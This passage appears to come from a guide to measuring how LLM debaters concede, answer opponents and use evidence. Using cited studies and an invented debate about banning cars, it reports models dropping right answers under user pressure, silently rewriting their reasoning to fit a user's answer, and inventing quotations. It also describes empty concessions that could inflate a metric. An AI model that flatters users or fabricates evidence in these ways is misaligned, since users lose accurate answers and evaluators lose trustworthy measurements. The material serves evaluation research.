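Both rates depend only on whether the model's answers match the answer key, not on why it changed them. A model that drops a wrong answer because its opponent sounded confident still gets credit for a correction. A model that gives up a right answer after a clever but misleading argument counts as capitulating, even if most people would have done the same.

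### Changes that no opponent caused

A model may change its answer just because someone asks it again. Hao and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, first answered 4,900 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro without communicating, and they disagreed on 1,048. Records were complete for 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question.

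Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In one, it reconsidered without any information about its peers. In another, it saw the peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. The conditions ran in parallel, so what a copy read in one could not affect its answer in another.

The researchers sorted the 5,200 cases by which condition was enough to change the answer:

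- In 1,923 cases (37%), the copy changed its answer with no information about its peers. The researchers call this reconsideration instability.
- In 960 cases, the copy kept its answer on reflection but switched to a peer's answer once it saw what the peers had chosen. They call this strict conformity.
- In 487 cases, the copy kept its answer in both of those conditions and switched to a peer's answer only when it could read the peers' reasons.
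- In 1,687 cases, the copy never changed its answer. The remaining 143 followed other patterns.

The strict-conformity rate leaves the unstable cases out of the denominator:

$$\text{strict-conformity rate} = \frac{\text{stable cases that switch to a peer's answer}}{\text{cases that are stable on reflection}} = \frac{960}{3277} = 29.3\%$$

Without this control, the peers would have looked much more influential. Copies changed 2,436 answers when they saw their peers' choices, but in 1,342 of those cases the same copy had also changed its answer without seeing them. The control may be too strict, because peers could have influenced some of the excluded changes.

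The table breaks these changes down by direction:

| When the copy changed its answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reflection, without peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| On seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only on seeing peers' reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The copies that changed their answers only after reading reasons introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. In these cases, switching after reading an argument was no more likely to improve the answer than switching after seeing an answer without reasons.

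The same data show how much the rates depend on the denominator. Of the 3,277 stable cases, 1,466 started right and 1,811 started wrong. After seeing the peers' answers, copies gave up 20.1% of the right answers and replaced 19.3% of the wrong ones with the right one. Peers look as harmful as helpful here because the second rate includes 891 cases in which no peer had the right answer. Without those cases, it rises to 37.9%. After adjusting for how many peers shared the copy's first answer, the two rates were about 24% and 33%.

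Evaluators have to measure how often each model changes its answers without an opposing argument. After reflection alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The prompt's wording also affects this rate. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told only to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The control should therefore use the same wording as the debate turn, with the opponent's argument removed.

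The researchers also tried to reduce conformity by prompting copies to think independently in the 20% of cases where they were most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Those copies then adopted fewer answers, both wrong and right, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

These results come from copies of one model that received each other's work once, so they may not hold for debates between different models over several rounds.

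### Pressure with and without reasons

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how readily models give way to a user who contradicts them. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and several Llama models, answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers then replied as a user, putting forward a different answer from another model. If the first answer was wrong, the user's answer was always right, so the results give both rates directly. (The paper itself uses "Correction Rate" for the difference between them.) These are averages across the eight models:

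| The user's reply | Correction rate | Capitulation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| The same with half the reasoning removed | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Another answer without reasoning, formally worded | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| A short objection to one step | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% |

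Including reasons in a reply made models more likely to give way, whether or not the reasons led to the right answer. But the reply that made models give way most often contained no reasons. Both it and the formal version proposed an answer, but models gave way to it more than four times as often.

Every model gave up wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of reply, so their concessions depended at least partly on whether the answer was wrong. The difference was sometimes tiny, though. When the user said what the answer should be, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 97.8% of its wrong answers and 97.5% of its right ones, while GPT-4.1 gave up 82.1% and 46.6%.

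These models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also had no condition in which a model simply answered again, so some of the changes may only reflect how much a model's answers normally vary. A model trained to be helpful may defer more to a user than to an opponent in a debate.

In the conversation logs, according to Kim and Khashabi, the models seldom apologised and instead distorted or discarded their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. A coder therefore shouldn't rely on explicit concessions alone, because looking for phrases such as "you're right" would miss many of these changes.

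### Agreement and confidence without a change of answer

A model can also express agreement without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* studied committees of two or three models discussing 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Before each turn, a model might be told to be friendly or hostile, or be given no instruction about tone. With each reply, it reported its current answer to the survey question and how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

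The tone instruction greatly affected reported agreement. Depending on the committee, models strongly agreed with 70.7% to 96.3% of messages under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. In two-member debates, models switched answers in only 4.1% of turns when both members were the same model, 5.2% when they came from the same model family and 4.8% when they came from different families. These figures combine all three tones, so they show that switching was rare overall but not whether tone affected it.

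Strong agreement is often not a concession, because the other model has just agreed too. Agreement is more informative after an objection. When a model strongly agreed with a peer that had just leaned towards disagreeing with it, it switched answers every time in the same-model and same-family committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each of these figures rests on 20 turns or fewer. When it leaned towards disagreement in return, it switched at most 3.1% of the time.

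Models also made real concessions that left their answers unchanged. In one debate, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and revised its explanation, but still rejected the statement. A coder would record two explicit concessions and no change of answer.

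Confidence ratings can rise while a debater faces objections. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models on assigned sides. The models privately rated their chance of winning after each of three speeches, and the average rating rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a rating above 75%, although their chances can't add up to more than 100%.

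The average also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even among models told that their chance was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50% to 57.1%.

Even if confidence rose on average, it may have fallen in individual debates. More importantly, Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters about winning, not about whether their assigned position was true. A debater could concede a point, think the concession made it look reasonable, and become more confident of winning.

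Asking a model to rate a specific claim may reveal smaller shifts. The committee study asked models to rate their own earlier statement explaining their answer from 1 to 7, once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of similar length. When Qwen3.8-27B and its peer were both leaning towards disagreement, its average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. In the same kind of exchange, the probability it gave to its chosen survey answer barely changed, from 91.2% to 90.9%.

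### Judging a concession when there is no right answer

Even without an answer key, a coder can check whether a concession was a reasonable response to the argument. This takes four steps:

1. Quote the passage in which the debater concedes, and state in one sentence what it has accepted.
2. Find the opponent's argument that prompted the concession.
3. Decide whether that argument, if true, would count against the claim that the debater gave up.
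4. Check whether the debater already had a good answer, such as a source it had cited or could have cited.

A's concession on disabled access passes because B directly objected to a ban without exemptions and A had no evidence against that objection. Suppose instead that A had written, "B cites a survey of tradespeople, so I accept that traffic will move to the surrounding streets." The survey is about costs to tradespeople, not where the cars would go, so this concession would fail the relevance check even though nobody knows whether a ban is a good idea.

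The relevance check is necessary because models can respond to text that only resembles an argument. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from a single peer in 500 cases, chosen from questions on which it had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64.8% of cases when the peer merely asserted that it was correct, and in 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the question. The generic text had no such effect on Qwen3-Plus, and it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible explanation specific to the question. Length alone may also have made the longer messages more persuasive.

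An opponent sometimes disagrees without offering an argument, and philosophers dispute whether that alone is a reason to change one's mind. As Freeborn and colleagues explain, conciliationists hold that disagreement from an equally capable peer should make a person less confident. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that the original evidence still counts, and that treating the peer's judgment as further evidence may mean counting the same evidence twice.

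In an assigned-side debate, the opponent would disagree whatever the truth was, so its disagreement is not evidence that the debater is wrong, and a concession without an argument behind it is a capitulation. In an open-position debate, the opponent's answer is at least some evidence. A coder could reasonably accept "you reached a different answer, so I am less sure" as a justified concession while rejecting a complete reversal made for the same reason.

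An evaluator can also weight each change of position by the quality of the reasoning behind it, but that requires a second, more subjective judgment. The four steps leave a record that another coder can check. Checking is especially useful for explicit concessions, which may be so rare that a few coding mistakes change the rate.

### Detecting empty concessions

If evaluators reward concessions, a model can raise its concession rate without accepting any of its opponent's claims. Suppose A had written, "B is right that disabled people matter, that tradespeople work hard and that nobody likes traffic." A careless coder would record concessions on all three of B's points. But A would not have accepted any of B's actual claims, which were that a ban would shut disabled people out, cost tradespeople money and move cars elsewhere.

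A debater can also concede a point that nobody made, and models seem to do something similar in essays. In Kim and colleagues' study of essays by people and models, one question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The typical answers from all five models granted that basic hygiene prevents disease before arguing against excessive cleanliness. Only two of the nine human writers made substantially the same argument. A model that writes this way in a debate may appear to be conceding when it is only following a familiar pattern.

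The text after a concession helps to show whether the concession was empty. Kim and colleagues labelled each paragraph in the essays by its role, including concession and rebuttal, and measured which roles followed which. The main difference they describe between people and models is in what follows a supporting paragraph. In the *New York Times* debates, people continued with more support 50.5% of the time and moved to a proposal 12.3% of the time. Models given only the question did so 36.0% and 29.4% of the time.

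The same method can be applied to concessions in a debate:

$$\text{follow-up rate for role } r = \frac{\text{concessions followed by a passage with role } r}{\text{concessions followed by any passage}}$$

The roles of the text after a concession might include narrowing the claim, rebutting the point just conceded, and changing the subject. A's concession leads to a narrower claim, a ban with an exemption. If a model usually concedes a point and then argues against that same point, most of its concessions are probably politeness. A proposal after a concession is harder to interpret, since models often move quickly to proposals anyway. The evaluator should compare what the model writes after concessions with what it writes after other kinds of passage.

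Before counting a concession, a coder can therefore require three things:

- It accepts a specific point that the opponent actually made.
- The debater had disputed that point, or accepting it weakens or narrows the debater's case.
- The debater doesn't take it back later without a new reason.

Tactical concessions can still meet the second condition, because a debater gives something up by granting even a minor point. The evaluator can report the rate before and after applying these conditions. In the altered debate, A's rate would drop from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3, but its original concession on disabled access would still count.

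## Measuring how fully a debater answers the other side

Competitive debaters track an argument on a flow sheet, a table with a row for each point and a column for each speech. They note each response in the row of the point it answers, so an empty cell means that the speaker didn't respond to that point in that speech. An evaluator can fill in the same table from a transcript and calculate how much of the other side's case each debater answered.

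*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes TreeDebater, a debating system that keeps a machine version of this table. After each speech, the system adds every new claim to a tree and labels it "proposed". When the other side attacks a claim, the system relabels it "attacked" and adds the attack as a branch beneath it. A branch that ends with the opponent's attack shows something the system hasn't answered yet, which helps it plan its next speech. The label "attacked" is too coarse for measurement because it covers both weak and decisive objections.

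### Filling in the flow table

A coder can fill in the table in three steps:

1. Split each turn into points before reading the replies. Two claims are separate points if the opponent could defeat one and leave the other standing.
2. Search all of the opponent's later turns for passages that respond to each point. One passage may respond to several points.
3. Grade the best response to each point:
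   - Ignored: no passage refers to the point.
   - Mentioned: a passage refers to the point but gives no reason to doubt it or to think it unimportant.
   - Answered: a passage gives such a reason.
   - Answered at its strongest part: the reason, if true, would defeat or seriously weaken the best support for the point.

If the debater accepts the point, the coder marks it as granted instead.

The answer rate's denominator is the number of points each turn is split into, so an arbitrary limit on that number can distort the rate. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had a model extract between one and four arguments from each turn. The average for English debates was 3.83, which means that more than 80% of turns reached the limit. Some of those turns may have contained five or six points.

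This is the flow table for the invented debate about banning cars:

| Point | B's reply | A's reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, air quality | The city replaced its diesel buses in the same year | No defence | Answered at its strongest part |
| A2, road deaths | Nothing | Nothing | Ignored |
| A3, shop revenue | The survey leaves out shops that closed | No defence | Answered at its strongest part |
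| A4, faster buses | "Everybody would like a faster bus" | Nothing | Mentioned |
| B1, disabled access | – | Accepts the point and proposes an exemption | Granted |
| B2, costs to tradespeople | – | Nothing | Ignored |
| B3, displaced traffic | – | Traffic returned to its old level within the year | Answered at its strongest part |

A's only evidence for its claim about cleaner air is the fall in nitrogen dioxide. B's reply gets the top grade because it offers another explanation for that fall. If B had said only that air monitors sometimes break down, it would still have answered A's point, but not the strongest part of it.

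### Mention rate, answer rate and importance

The two basic rates have the same denominator:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{\text{opponent's points that the debater refers to}}{\text{opponent's points that the debater had a later turn to answer}}$$

$$\text{answer rate} = \frac{\text{opponent's points that get a reply bearing on their content}}{\text{opponent's points that the debater had a later turn to answer}}$$

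B mentions 3 of A's 4 points (75%) and answers 2 (50%). A mentions 2 of B's 3 points (67%) and answers 1 (33%) if granting a point doesn't count as answering it. If the coder also counts the two objections in B's reply as points, A has answered 1 of 5 (20%).

Neither rate takes account of how much each point matters. A weighted version does:

$$\text{weighted answer rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

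Here $w_i$ is the importance of point $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the debater answered it and 0 if not. Suppose a coder rates importance from 0 to 3 and gives road deaths a 3, air quality a 2, and shop revenue and faster buses a 1 each. B answered points worth 3 out of 7, so its weighted rate is 43%. This is lower than its unweighted rate of 50% because B ignored the most important point.

The coder should set the weights before reading the replies. Prasad and Nguyen prompted their judge to consider which arguments are most central to the motion, and whether dropping an argument seriously weakens the side that dropped it. These questions are useful, but a judge who has just read the whole debate may think a point is important merely because the debaters spent a long time on it. Using TreeDebater's visit counts as weights has the same drawback, because the system estimates importance partly from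 how often the debate has returned to a claim. A debater could therefore make a point look unimportant by ignoring it.

TreeDebater also scores arguments before the debate starts, which avoids this problem. It generates possible counterarguments, replies to those counterarguments and so on, then calculates what an argument $x$ would be worth after $k$ further steps:

$$f_k(x) = f_0(x) - \gamma \max_{y} f_{k-1}(y)$$

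The score $f_0(x)$ is the argument's initial strength, $y$ ranges over the possible counterarguments, and $\gamma$ reduces their effect because the opponent may not reply. If an argument starts at 0.8, its best counterargument scores 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the argument is worth $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$ after one step. The initial score $f_0$ is the better choice for weighting answers, because a dropped point keeps its initial strength when the opponent never makes the counterargument that the formula subtracts.

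Wang and colleagues designed TreeDebater to spend its limited time on the most important exchanges, and people who compared whole debates preferred it 3.5 times as often as an earlier debating system. This result only weakly supports answering selectively, because TreeDebater also prepared arguments in advance and revised its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience.

### Granting a point and answering it

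A debater rebuts, concedes or leaves unanswered each point it had a turn to answer. The shares of points in these three groups add up to 1, so the answer rate can't be independent of the concession rate. If conceding a point counts as answering it, every concession raises both rates. If it doesn't, a debater that concedes 40% of the points can't have an answer rate above 60%.

An evaluator who then finds a correlation between the two indicators may have found only this arithmetic. The choice also decides who looks better in the invented debate:

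| Treatment of conceded points | A's answer rate | B's answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as answered | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Count them as not answered | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Leave them out | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The best option is to leave conceded points out of the answer rate, because each act then counts only once. When a debater grants part of a point and disputes the rest, the coder can split the point in two, counting the granted part as a concession and including the disputed part in the answer rate.

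A debater can still raise its answer rate by conceding points it would otherwise ignore. If A had also conceded the point about tradespeople, its rate would have risen to 1 of 1. The evaluator should therefore publish the numbers of rebutted, conceded and unanswered points beside the rate. A rebutted 1 point, conceded 1 and left 1 unanswered, while B rebutted 2, conceded none and left 2 unanswered.

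### What shared vocabulary can detect

Filling in a flow table by hand takes time, so researchers have tried several automatic substitutes. The simplest is to check whether a debater uses the other side's words. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applied this check to 108 public debates between teams of human experts. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more support won.

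The researchers identified each side's talking points, the 20 words that most distinguished its introduction from its opponent's. In a debate about whether millennials "don't stand a chance", these included "debt" and "boomer" for one side and "economy" and "volunteer" for the other. They then measured how much of a side's speech went to the other side's words:

$$\text{opponent-coverage} = \frac{\text{content words that are among the opponent's talking points}}{\text{all content words that the side uses}}$$

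Self-coverage applies the same calculation to the side's own talking points. When the open discussion began, self-coverage fell and opponent-coverage rose (p < 0.001 for both), so the measure detects some interaction between the sides. Self-coverage fell slightly more for the eventual winners, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.08).

The clearer result is that winners took up more of the words their opponents introduced during the discussion than losers did (p < 0.01). A word counted as taken up if the other side then used it at least twice, and there were about ten such words per debate. Winners also tended to move away from the talking points in both sides' opening speeches, so an answer rate that covers only those points could miss the exchanges that distinguished winners from losers.

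Zhang and colleagues used these measures to predict the winner and were right 63% of the time, or 65% after selecting the most useful ones. Predictions based on the number of words and turns did no better than chance, so winning wasn't simply a matter of talking more. But this result is about persuading an audience, and it comes from a small set of debates.

Shared vocabulary is a crude way to count answers. Three annotators checked 50 of the words that opponents had taken up. The opponents challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7. The annotators rejected the match in 13 cases, often because the two sides used the same word for different ideas, and the remaining 4 were unclear. An evaluator who counted all 50 as rebuttals would have been right only about half the time.

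The invented debate would cause similar errors. B's objection to the air report mentions diesel buses, so it shares a distinctive word with A's point about bus speeds, even though it doesn't answer that point. B's empty remark that everybody would like a faster bus would also match A's point.

### Peer-reference rate

Another automatic method looks for explicit references to other debaters. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, defines the peer-reference rate as follows:

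$$\text{peer-reference rate} = \frac{\text{turns with another debater's name and a stance word}}{\text{all turns}}$$

The stance words are "agree", "disagree", "challenge" and "support". A program can apply the rule without judgment, so the same transcript always gets the same result.

In the experiment, three small and medium-sized models discussed how 20 world events might affect US inflation. They discussed each event five times under each format, giving 100 matched runs of two rounds each. In the within-round format, models saw only what others had already written in the current round. In the cross-round format, they saw only the previous round. A third format was like the cross-round one, but a judge model also influenced the speaking order and silenced the lowest-ranked model in the second round.

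The average peer-reference rates were 0.320, 0.282 and 0.256 respectively. Only the difference between the within-round format and the format with silencing was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Even this ranking depends on the denominator, which includes turns in which a model had no peer's message to refer to. In the within-round format, the first speaker in each round saw nothing from the others, so only 4 of 6 turns could contain a genuine reference. In the cross-round format, only 3 of 6 could. Counting only these turns gives rates of about 48% for the within-round format and 56% for the cross-round format, which reverses their order.

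The rule also misses most of the ways people and models answer one another. In the invented debate, B rebuts two points without naming A. A writes "B is right" and "I accept the point", but neither phrase contains one of the four stance words. Both debaters' replies therefore score zero. A model that wrote only "I agree with Agent B" would get full credit.

### Rebuttal scores from a model judge

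A language model can recognise a reply even if it uses none of the expected words. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored replies for rebuttal precision from 1 to 10. According to its instructions, a high-scoring reply addresses a specific argument, finds the exact error, explains why it is wrong and shows how it affects the conclusion. General agreement, general disagreement and summaries score low.

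The study used four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered questions and revised their answers over several rounds. In the basic condition, each copy saw the others' answers and updated its own. A second condition added an instruction to evaluate those answers and respond with support, counterarguments or questions. In the full method, TrueMAD, each copy also wrote advice addressed to each of the others before they revised. These are the average precision scores:

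| Condition | Competition maths | Graduate science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answers only | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.84 |
| With the added instruction | 3.41 | 4.53 | 4.99 |
| With individual advice (TrueMAD) | 3.82 | 4.86 | 5.42 |

TrueMAD had the highest score on all three sets of questions. Averaged across them, the gains from the added instruction alone were nearly two-thirds of TrueMAD's in precision but only about a sixth in the copies' accuracy. The accuracy figures vary between runs, so the exact fraction isn't reliable. But wording a prompt to encourage rebuttals can evidently raise the precision score without making the answers much more accurate.

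The scores are also hard to interpret when the copies agree or a peer is right. The instructions are to look for an error, and a correct argument may not contain one. A low average could mean that the rebuttals were poor or that there was nothing to rebut.

Rebuttal precision measures only what a reply contains, so it would not give an answer rate even with a perfect judge. B's reply contains two specific objections and could score well even though it ignores road deaths. To measure coverage, an evaluator can give the model judge one point at a time, along with the opponent's later turns, and ask it to choose a grade and quote the passage that justifies it. A person can then check the quotation.

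Some judging systems already assess the interaction between debaters separately from other qualities. *Debatrix* (2024) uses language models to analyse each speech and can prompt them to comment separately on argument, language and clash, meaning how each side's arguments address the other's. It then combines these comments into an overall judgment.

shippy, in *DebateFlow*, a software repository for testing model judges, offers a more detailed rubric:

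- Clash engagement is whether each side addresses its opponent's arguments or talks past them.
- Burden fulfilment is whether each side proves what it has to prove.
- Rebuttal quality is how specific and deep the refutations are.
- Argument extension is whether arguments develop across turns or merely repeat the opening.
- Strategic adaptation is whether speakers adjust to what the opponent actually does.

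Mention rate fits best under clash engagement, and the higher grades in the flow table fit under rebuttal quality. The two can easily overlap, since a debater that ignores all of the other side's arguments also fails to rebut them.

Language models write the four-turn debates. The program can plant a weakness in one side: weak evidence, dropped arguments, logical gaps or a failure to meet the burden of proof. When the planted weakness is dropped arguments, an evaluator knows which side should have the lower answer rate, if the model followed the instruction. In February 2026, the repository had no published results or releases, and no results seem to have appeared since.

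### Debates that repeat earlier arguments

A debate can have plenty of replies and still go nowhere, because the speakers keep returning to the same claims. Lai measured this with prior-argument similarity. A model first extracts the claims from each turn, and a second model turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares each claim with every claim from earlier turns, keeps the highest similarity, and averages these values over the turn:

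$$\text{prior-argument similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \text{sim}(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the claims in the current turn, and $c_j$ is any claim from an earlier turn, by either side. In one English debate, the claims that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively" and "can be evaluated objectively" had a similarity of 0.997.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from university competitions in six languages. Each debate had eight turns, and each model kept the same role in every language version of a motion. Chinese was the only language with higher similarity than English under all three models used to compare claims. The main comparison model gave average similarities of 0.708 for Chinese and 0.662 for English.

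Most of that gap seems to come from the language itself. When Lai translated a sample of the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, the gap fell from 0.047 to 0.009. When the English debates used for comparison had also been translated into Chinese and back, the gap was 0.014, so a small difference in content may remain.

High similarity also doesn't mean that a debater has nothing new to say. A good rebuttal often has to repeat the claim it attacks. A model labelled 200 English and Chinese pairs from the most similar 10%:

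| Role of the later claim | Both languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting or replying to the earlier one | 35.0% | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Refining or extending it | 36.5% | 32.0% | 41.0% |
| Merely restating it | 28.5% | 40.0% | 17.0% |

Chinese claims were about twice as likely as English ones to be in this top 10% (13.7% against 6.3%), but those in it were much less likely to be restatements. Multiplying the two rates for each language suggests that highly similar restatements made up about 2.3% of Chinese claims and 2.5% of English ones. Another estimate, which applies human labels pooled across both languages to all the claims, puts substantive repetition at 23.7% in Chinese and 18.4% in English. The two estimates use different labels and cover different ranges of similarity, so it's unclear whether the Chinese debates were more repetitive.

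For individual pairs, the similarity score correlated only weakly with human judgments of repetition (rank correlation 0.195). It is more useful for comparing large sets of debates. Gemini 3.5 Flash tended to give lower quality scores to debates with higher similarity. With the motion held constant, a 0.01 increase in similarity was associated with a 0.16-point decrease in argumentative development on a ten-point scale.

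Instructing speakers to add something new lowered similarity in every language and raised Gemini's scores for argumentative development by 0.90 points in English and 0.96 in Chinese. Engagement, which includes addressing the opponent, rose by 0.70 in English but by only 0.10 in Chinese, too little to distinguish from no change. Saying new things and answering the other side are therefore worth measuring separately.

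In a flow table, similarity could help a coder find the earlier claim that a passage refers to. The coder would still have to decide whether the passage answers the claim, develops it or only repeats it.

### How the answer rate can be inflated

A debater can quote a point and seem to reply without answering it. Suppose B had written, "A tells us that deaths inside the zone fell once the cars had gone. Voters deserve a more serious debate than this." Counting shared words would record strong engagement with road deaths. To check for this, the coder can delete everything that repeats or paraphrases the point and read the rest. If the remaining text gives no reason to doubt the point or to think it unimportant, the coder grades the point "mentioned".

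An answer to a weaker version of the point is harder to spot. B said that some disabled people can reach the centre only by car. If A had replied that many disabled people take the bus, the reply would have been relevant and possibly true, but it would not have addressed the people who can't get there without a car. To catch this, the coder can write down the point and its best support before reading the reply, then assume that everything in the reply is true. If the best support still stands, the reply hasn't answered the strongest part of the point. The evaluator can also report how many answers reached the top grade, since a model that mostly answers weaker versions of points will have a high answer rate but few top grades.

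The opponent can also distort the rate by making many trivial points. Suppose A had added six, such as that car horns are annoying and car parks are ugly. If B had dismissed each in a sentence, its rate would have risen from 50% to 80% (8 of 10 points), although it still hadn't answered the point about road deaths. If B had sensibly ignored all six, its rate would have fallen to 20%.

The weighted rate deals with this if the coder gives a weight of 0 to any point that would make no difference to the motion even if true. B's weighted rate then stays at 43% whether or not it answers the six extra points. The evaluator should report the number of zero-weight points for each debater, because a model that makes many of them also leaves its opponents less room to answer the rest of its case.

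## Measuring how well a debater uses evidence

In the flow table for the invented debate about banning cars, A's answer on displaced traffic got the top grade on the assumption that the traffic count A cited was real. Measuring A's use of evidence requires looking up that count.

### Four questions about each source

A coder can ask four questions about each cited item, stopping at the first "no":

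1. Does it exist? The coder looks for the document itself, not for other mentions of it.
2. Does it contain what the debater claims? The coder compares the debater's wording with the passage, including dates, places and quantities.
3. Does it bear on the disputed point? A source can contain exactly what the debater claims and still make no difference to the disagreement.
4. Is it strong evidence? This depends on how its authors collected the data, whether they have an interest in the result, and whether something else could explain it.

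The first three questions have yes-or-no answers. Strength is a matter of degree, so the coder grades it weak, fair or strong.

The second question is easy to confuse with the third and fourth, because debaters usually cite a source for a specific fact and then draw a broader conclusion. The air report passes the second question if it records the fall in nitrogen dioxide, whatever caused it.

Suppose that a coder looks up all seven sources from the invented debate:

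| Source | Exists | Contains the claim | Bears on the point | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, air report (A) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak: the city replaced its diesel buses in the same year |
| E2, casualty table (A) | Yes | No: deaths fell across the whole city, but not inside the zone | – | – |
| E3, retail survey (A) | Yes | Yes | No: the centre had already been car-free for ten years | – |
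| E4, bus study (A) | No | – | – | – |
| E5, traffic count (A) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong: it covers every street around the zone for a year |
| E6, tradespeople survey (B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair: the sample is large, but the trade association has an interest |
| E7, traffic model (B) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair: it has predicted traffic well in other cities |

The retail survey is the least obvious case. A said that traders in a car-free centre took more money a year later, and the survey contains those figures. But the centre had already been car-free for ten years, so the rise is not evidence about introducing a ban. B missed this and objected only that the survey left out shops that had closed.

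### Counts, rates, precision and recall

The citation count is the number of different items a debater cites. The evidence support rate is the share of them that pass the first two questions. Two related measures use citations and claims as their units:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims needing support that a citation supports}}{\text{claims needing support}}$$

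A citation is one use of an item. If A had cited the traffic count for three claims and it supported only two, those citations would add two successes out of three to A's precision. For the support rate, the traffic count would be a single item, and it would fail because it didn't contain everything A claimed. Each source in the invented debate appears only once, so precision and the support rate are the same:

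| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | 5 | 2 |
| Evidence support rate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Citation precision | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Citation recall | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Sound items (pass the first three questions) | 2 | 2 |

A has the higher count, B has the higher support rate, and they tie on sound items. If a sound item also had to qualify as at least fair evidence, B would lead 2 to 1, because A's air report is weak evidence.

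The recall figures depend on which claims need support. A makes five such claims, which are its four opening points and its claim about displaced traffic. B makes four, which are its three opening points and its claim that the city replaced its diesel buses. The coder leaves out B's comments about what the air report and the survey omit, since anyone can check those in the documents. B gives no source for its point about disabled access, but A accepts the point. If the coder exempts claims that both sides accept, B's recall rises to 2 of 3 (67%) and exceeds A's.

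A debater that cites nothing has no support rate, because the denominator is zero. Recording the rate as 0% would treat citing nothing the same as citing bad evidence, and recording it as 100% would reward the debater for citing nothing. The evaluator should report these debates separately, along with their recall, which is zero if any claim needed support.

### Checking quotations against a closed text

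In a closed-source debate, the debaters argue from a text that the judge can't read in full, but a program can check their quotations against it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this method for questions about science-fiction stories. Each debater put its quotations between tags, and a program searched the story for the same words, marking exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

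Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even though Khan and colleagues had told them not to. An evaluator should therefore use the program's count of valid quotations rather than infer the number from what the judge found convincing.

The program's labels also showed that debaters differed in how they quoted. GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotations, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more of theirs. The Claude models quoted more often, but in shorter pieces. Every base model used more verified quotations when Khan and colleagues generated several versions of each speech and kept the one that a preference model rated most persuasive. The preference model was GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged the tournament, so the result partly reflects GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

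Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also marked quotations as valid or invalid for the judge. They trained Llama 3 8B to win debates about short stories, and after training its speeches contained 96% more quoted words. A version trained for consultancy used 70% fewer quotes, although this trend was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first. A coder should therefore count each quotation only once.

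More quoted words don't necessarily mean better evidence. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues print, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater argues that the family wants to make money, and quotes the grandfather's complaint that a certain year's vehicles were never any good. If those words are in the story, the quotation passes an exact-match check, but it hardly bears on why the family is travelling.

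Exact matching can't check a paraphrase either. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates where human judges chose the wrong answer, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A debater whose evidence is good but scattered might therefore quote little.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may follow the warning about unverified quotations more reliably. The matching program works the same way whichever model is debating.

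### Checking sources on the open web

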